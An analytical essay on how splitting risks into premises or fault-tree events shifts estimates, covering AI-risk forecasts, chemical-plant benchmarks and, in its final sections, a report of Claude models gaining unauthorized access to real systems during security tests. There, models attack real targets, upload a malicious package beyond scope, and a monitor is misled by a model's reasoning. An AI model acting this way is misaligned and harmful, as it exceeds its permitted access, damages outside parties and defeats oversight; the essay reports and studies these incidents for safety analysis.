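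The forecasters' May 2023 medians imply a 42% probability that premises 1 to 3 are all true, about twice Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 21%. Given those three premises, the medians imply a 0.5% probability that premises 4 to 6 are all true, about one-fiftieth of his 25%. Carlsmith and the forecasters used the same tree of order 6, so order can't explain the difference. Dividing the argument into premises showed that they disagree mostly about whether power-seeking AI would do enormous damage and whether anyone would then stop it. They also disagree about premise 6, but Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

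In May 2023 the product of the medians was a fifth of the median overall estimate, as critics of premise chains would expect, but in September 2022 it was three times the median overall estimate. Neither gap shows that any forecaster was inconsistent.

### Why medians don't multiply

Suppose three forecasters estimate two premises, and each multiplies their own answers correctly.

| Ann | Ben | Cay | Product of the medians | Median of the products |
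|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.18 |

The product of the medians is too high in one row and too low in the other, although nobody has made a mistake. The two results would always match if the three forecasters ranked in the same order, from lowest to highest, on every premise.

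The superforecasters' answers were very different. One gave 100% to premises 2 and 3 but 0.001% to premise 4. A single very low answer makes a person's product tiny but barely changes the median for that premise. Twenty of the 21 who worked alone in 2022 gave a number for every premise, and the median of their individual products is about 0.14%, roughly a sixth of the product of the medians.

To find out whether dividing the question changed anyone's answer, one has to compare each person's overall estimate with their own product. For about a dozen of the 21, the two match apart from rounding, so these forecasters probably just multiplied. Four gave clearly different figures:

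| Product of own six answers | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
| 16% | 12% |

Three of the four forecasters gave an overall estimate higher than the product of their premise estimates, which mildly supports the critics. But four is a very small sample, and a forecaster whose overall estimate is 700 times the product may have misread a question or had a broader outcome in mind. The survey also asked whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from estimating the catastrophe directly, and in which direction. It asked this after the forecasters had worked through the premises, so none of them gave a direct estimate before seeing the list.

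The superforecasters also answered a shorter set of questions. Their medians were 40% for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if that happens, 6% for an existential catastrophe from loss of control of it by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the 0.2% from six premises. The shorter version also allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and defines the technology differently, so the gap can't be attributed only to the difference between order 2 and order 6.

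Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat after the exercise but did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments did not persuade him, and he was unsure how much to trust their forecasts on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

### Correlated opinions and dependent events

Twelve other people, many of them philosophers or AI safety researchers, had reviewed Carlsmith's argument earlier. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Most of these figures are also the product of the reviewer's answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, however, worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his six answers multiply to 44%.

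In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's argument is framed around how humanity might avoid catastrophe, rather than how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought this framing could bias Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards low estimates. The probabilities he gave the premises still multiply to 30%, so someone who is worried about every premise need not get a low total from this format.

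A 2023 analysis of the reviewers' answers found that in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises, reviewers who gave a higher probability to one premise tended to give a higher probability to the other. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

The analyst warned readers to trust this "almost not at all". The 15 correlations are not independent, because each premise appears in five of them. A low probability of getting these data by chance also does not mean a low probability that chance produced them. The analyst admitted that they might not have included the result in the post had it pointed the other way. Soares had not answered all six questions, so the analyst filled in five of his answers by dividing up two figures of 95%, which made him uniformly pessimistic on all five. Without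 Soares, 10 of the 15 correlations are positive.

Even a solid correlation of this kind between people's estimates would not show that the events depend on each other. Gloomy people may give high probabilities both to rain in London and to a strike in Lima, though neither event affects the other. Conversely, if everyone agreed that a failed test makes a failed monitor much more likely and gave identical answers, there would be no correlation across people, although the events are strongly dependent. Carlsmith's reviewers gave conditional probabilities, so their answers should already reflect any dependence they recognized between the premises.

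Correlated opinions do matter to someone who is unsure whom to believe. If one adviser thinks every premise likely and another thinks every premise unlikely, then each time a premise comes true, that person should trust the first adviser more and raise the probability of the next premise. In the same way, each stage Trump passed made it more likely that he was a strong candidate. The analyst thought that failing to update like this was the main error behind the multiple-stage fallacy. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on the 13 correlations.

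### When a part seems likelier than the whole

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, conducted in late 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey comes closer to an experiment because it randomly assigned each person one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

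| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause such a disaster. In a fault tree, "future AI advances" would be an OR gate, with loss of control as one input and everything else, such as deliberate misuse, as another. The probability of the whole is therefore

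P(any route) = P(loss of control) + P(only other routes).

The last term can't be negative, so the whole must be at least as probable as the part. If one person had given both medians, their answers would leave a probability of minus 5% for all the other routes.

No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw at most one of the questions. Chance differences between the groups probably don't explain the whole gap. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and with groups this large, a gap that size would arise less than 1% of the time if the wording made no difference. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per question, also gave medians of 5% and 10%. Chance could still explain part of the gap, especially since people favour round numbers and a small shift can move a median from 5% to 10%.

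Naming a mechanism may have made disaster easier to imagine, as in the laboratory studies of unpacking. Some respondents may also have read the narrower question as asking what would happen *if* humans couldn't control AI. Either way, the survey is good evidence that describing a part of the risk can change the answer, but it can't show which answer is better. Raising the broad median to 10% or lowering the narrow one to 5% would make the two consistent.

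Katja Grace's *FAQ* (2025), which defends the survey's methods, applies the part-whole rule to all three questions. Grace reasons that if researchers put at least 5% on a narrower version of the risk, they should put at least 5% on the general risk. This is valid, but applying the same rule to the 10% median would put the general risk at 10% or more, twice the figure researchers gave when asked about it directly. Grace lists inconsistency across framings among the survey's most serious limitations.

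The same survey contains a larger discrepancy about the timing of AI progress. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had considered four jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that this may have shifted respondents' expectations, but they don't know what caused the 69-year gap.

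Response format can matter more than either of these divisions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace says that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once.

### Forecasts from 2026

Comparing a direct estimate from one group with a premise-by-premise estimate from another is less reliable than comparing randomly chosen halves of one group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% before the event when asked a slightly altered version of Grace's broad question. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for more than two years since Grace's survey, so one can't tell how much the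 change in wording affected the result.

The outcomes may also differ. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. Anyone comparing a product of premise probabilities with a direct estimate first has to check that both have the same top event.

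The Forecasting Research Institute avoids both problems by asking the same panel about a whole and its part. In May and June 2026 it asked AI experts how likely it was that more than 10% of the world's population would die within a five-year period, from any cause and from AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians for 2100 of 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. The institute also divided each expert's figure for AI by their figure for all causes, and the median share was 67%. This is better than dividing one median by the other, though here both methods give 67%.

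This time the forecast risk from AI is smaller than the forecast risk from all causes, perhaps because people find it easier to be consistent when they answer both questions. Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, and the split between AI and other causes is disputed. Experts who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. On that view, an AI-assisted pandemic belongs under both "AI" and "disease", and a modeller who treated the two as separate basic events would count it twice.

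Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) divided the risk much more finely in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from dangerous capabilities to loss of privacy. The panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if no new safeguards were added. Examples of catastrophic harm include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

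These figures barely constrain the total chance of a catastrophe. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities, the likeliest risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since an AI that helps make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They also warn that their figures are averages of beliefs, and that small changes to the definitions of severity could move a risk across the 10% line. Each of the 24 risks would be a cut set of order 1 in a simple tree, so order doesn't help narrow the range.

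Even the lower end looks high compared with the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's median forecasts were a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if so, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying those medians gives about 16%. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, even though the outcome it was forecasting is in most respects worse. Dividing the risk finely may have raised that panel's estimates, as it did in the laboratory, but Saeri and colleagues also counted harm to democracy and privacy and used means, which a few very worried experts can pull up.

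Forecasters may never learn which estimates of existential catastrophe were right, but they can check smaller forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also predicted the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2026, with medians of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. An organizer could randomly ask half of such a panel for the total and the other half for each type of crime, then use the FBI's figures to see which half came closer.

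## How analysts divide the same plant or incident into events

Engineers who analyse a plant choose the events themselves, unlike forecasters, who usually answer questions that someone else has divided up. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, began giving separate teams the same system to analyse. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of these exercises, on systems reliability, common cause failures, human reliability and accident sequences.

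In the Systems Reliability Benchmark Exercise, which came first, each team gave an error range much narrower than the spread of values across the teams. Anyone who read only one team's analysis would therefore have underestimated the uncertainty. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, cite a 1986 paper on the exercise by their co-author Aniello Amendola.

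In the second exercise, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), a contractor's report, notes that the available data may affect how much detail an analysis needs, so two competent teams could stop at different levels for good reasons. In *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues (1989) warned that when failures depend on each other, different teams' results for the same system can differ by several orders of magnitude. Greenpeace commissioned their review, but a later project in the chemical industry found differences just as large.

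### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In the ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven teams from six countries analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Six of the teams estimated how often each accident in a shared set would happen. For one accident, the highest estimate was about 25,000 times the lowest.

The teams disagreed partly about what the events were. For one pipe, they assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the whole contents escaped at once, while others took it to mean that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held. One team estimated that the inner tank would break once in a million years, and that the ammonia would then spill outside the wall 4% of the time. The cut set for a rupture has order 1 if only the inner tank has to fail and order 2 if the wall has to fail as well.

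The project gave the teams the same facts, such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries, but no common fault tree, and the teams recalculated. For a break in one 10-inch pipe, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 20,000 to about 6. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining gaps as mostly one or two orders of magnitude. However, the estimates for the rupture of a truck's tank moved further apart, from a ratio of about 150 to about 3,100.

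The teams' basic events overlapped only partly, so they couldn't run their models on the same inputs, and nobody could work out how much of the disagreement came from the trees and how much from the data. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that different ways of dividing a system should in theory give similar frequencies if analysts adapt the data consistently, but in practice the choice of division may bias the results.

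One team's treatment of the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks may be an example. The team split "the arm breaks or comes loose" into four events: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange (the rim where two pipes join) is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Failure data existed only for the first, and the team's guesses for the other three made up most of the total. That total was one accident in about 480 years, 350 times the next highest estimate. The other five teams' estimates differed from one another by at most a factor of 40.

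Any one of the four events is enough on its own, so the cut-set order is 1 with or without the split. The high total fits the laboratory finding that people judge an event more likely when they see its parts listed, but another possible explanation is that the other teams overlooked real causes. The exercise compared the teams' results only with one another, not with accident records, so it can't show which explanation is right.

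### Ranking accidents by order

The seventh team ranked each accident by the number of independent events needed to cause it, which is in effect the accident's order. It did not estimate frequencies. The table lists some of the team's counts beside the other teams' recalculated estimates.

| Accident | Events needed | Median estimate, per million years | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm fails | 1 | 2.6 | 0.15 to 2,100 |
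| Truck tank ruptures | 1 or 2 | 0.07 | 0.0015 to 4.7 |
| 4-inch pipe breaks | 2 | 3.7 | 0.73 to 14 |
| Pressurized tank ruptures | 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 13 |
| Ship unloading arm fails | more than 3 | 480 | 13 to 8,000 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | more than 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.5 |

One of the seven teams ranked accidents by order, which put a failure of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that this team counted barriers without considering how strong they were. The other six teams all ranked the arm's failure as the most likely accident. Their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of about 600, but each team would have told the plant's owner to look at it first. Those estimates could be wrong too, but it would be surprising if all six teams had made the same mistake about the arm.

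Analysts agree more when they share conventions. *Benchmark risk analysis models* compared five sets of Dutch tools and found results largely within one order of magnitude, with bigger differences where the method was less established. The results agree partly because they rest on the same official handbooks, so their agreement doesn't prove that the handbooks divide a plant in the best way. Analysts of AI incidents have no such handbooks yet.

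### An AI incident as one failure or four

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to find a piece of information hidden on a target machine. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it.

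The assessment names at least seven conditions behind this incident:

- A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.
- The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access.
- The prompt did not say which systems were off limits.
- The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests.
- No live monitor stopped the run.
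- The model discounted evidence that it had reached the real internet.
- The model was willing to risk harm in order to finish its task.

The simplest coding is a single event, "the test environment was not isolated", which gives a cut set of order 1. Anthropic's first account, in July, came close to this by describing the incidents as closer to operational failures. But an open connection was not enough to cause an incident. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the three incidents it found at first involved six of them, according to TechSpot. If even 1% of those runs had a working connection, about 1,400 ended without an incident. The single-event coding suits an engineer whose job is to repair the test environment, because it takes the model's behaviour as given.

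A fuller coding has a cut set of order 4, with four events joined by AND: the connection is open (N), the usual safeguards are off (S), no live monitor stops the run (M), and the model goes ahead against real systems (B).

### Which conditions were necessary

The evidence for N, S and M is fairly good. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated. It also tested its safeguards on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth, and found that the classifiers that block cyberattacks would have stopped all three, as would the live monitors it has built since.

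S is an unusual failure, though, because the classifiers react to the instructions for the exercise and would have ended the test almost immediately if left on. A modeller could reasonably treat S as part of normal operation, which leaves a cut set of order 3.

Anthropic's researchers studied Mythos 5's behaviour by editing what it had just read and restarting it from points in the middle of the run.

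| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before its next step | Stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| More evidence that the internet was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
| A plain statement that the system it was contacting was on the public internet | Never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time |

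The missing limit on scope probably mattered, but it may not have been necessary. Anthropic later ran 150 simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. (The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.)

It is harder to say whether the model had to discount the evidence. At one point in the run, extra evidence raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it. Splitting B by AND into "the model misreads the evidence" and "the model is willing to risk harm" raises the order from 4 to 5 and implies that a model that read the evidence correctly would have stopped. The replays support this only when the evidence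 left no doubt. "The model is not certain that the target is real" would be a more accurate event, but it is so likely that including it does little except raise the order.

All four prompts said that there was no internet access, so comparing the incidents can't show whether that statement was necessary. Belief in a simulation wasn't necessary for another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, apparently because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, more evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (69% before, 67% after), but a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero. A single box labelled "the model misjudges its situation" would hide that the two models needed different corrections.

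### One cause behind two safeguards

The investigation also found a shared cause of failure that a fault tree drawn in advance could easily have missed. Someone planning the tests might have counted the model's own restraint and a monitor that reads its reasoning as two protections. When Anthropic later ran one such monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

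The same faulty reasoning would therefore have defeated both protections, as a false log misled both reviewers in the earlier example. A tree with separate events for the model's restraint and the monitor has order 2, and adding the reasoning as a shared event lowers the order to 1. But the same monitor would have flagged the two other incidents studied in depth, and the newer live monitors caught all three.

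Carlsmith and Soares could only reason about whether early accidents would prompt a correction, because nobody can rerun the decades up to 2070 with one premise changed. Anthropic's researchers could change one condition at a time and count the results, which is close to the intervention that philosophers of causation ask for. But their replays kept the earlier part of each run, so some of the misbehaviour may have come from the model continuing what it had already been doing.

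### What an incident leaves open

An incident shows that one combination of events was enough, but a smaller combination may also be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it access, so there was no configuration error. A fault tree based only on Anthropic's four incidents would have made such an error look necessary.

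An incident's recorded outcome may also be unusual. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it recognized a real company's name. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. An analyst who had only the original record might have listed the model's restraint as a safeguard that worked.

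None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The repository removed the malicious package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that the 15 machines belonged to security companies that were scanning new packages. The further events needed to turn such an incident into a catastrophe have never occurred, so investigators cannot determine how many there are or whether they share causes.

Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace causes. TechSpot mentions a misunderstanding involving Anthropic, so a modeller could split the configuration error into the misunderstanding and the failure to notice it. A modeller could also trace the model's behaviour back to its training. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the misbehaviour, though it found no single root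 cause. Someone interested in training might make the omission a basic event, while someone responsible for running tests would probably leave it out.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so other researchers could repeat the Ispra exercise on an AI incident. Several teams could independently draw fault trees from the transcript, then compare their basic events, the order of their trees and the safeguards they would fix first.
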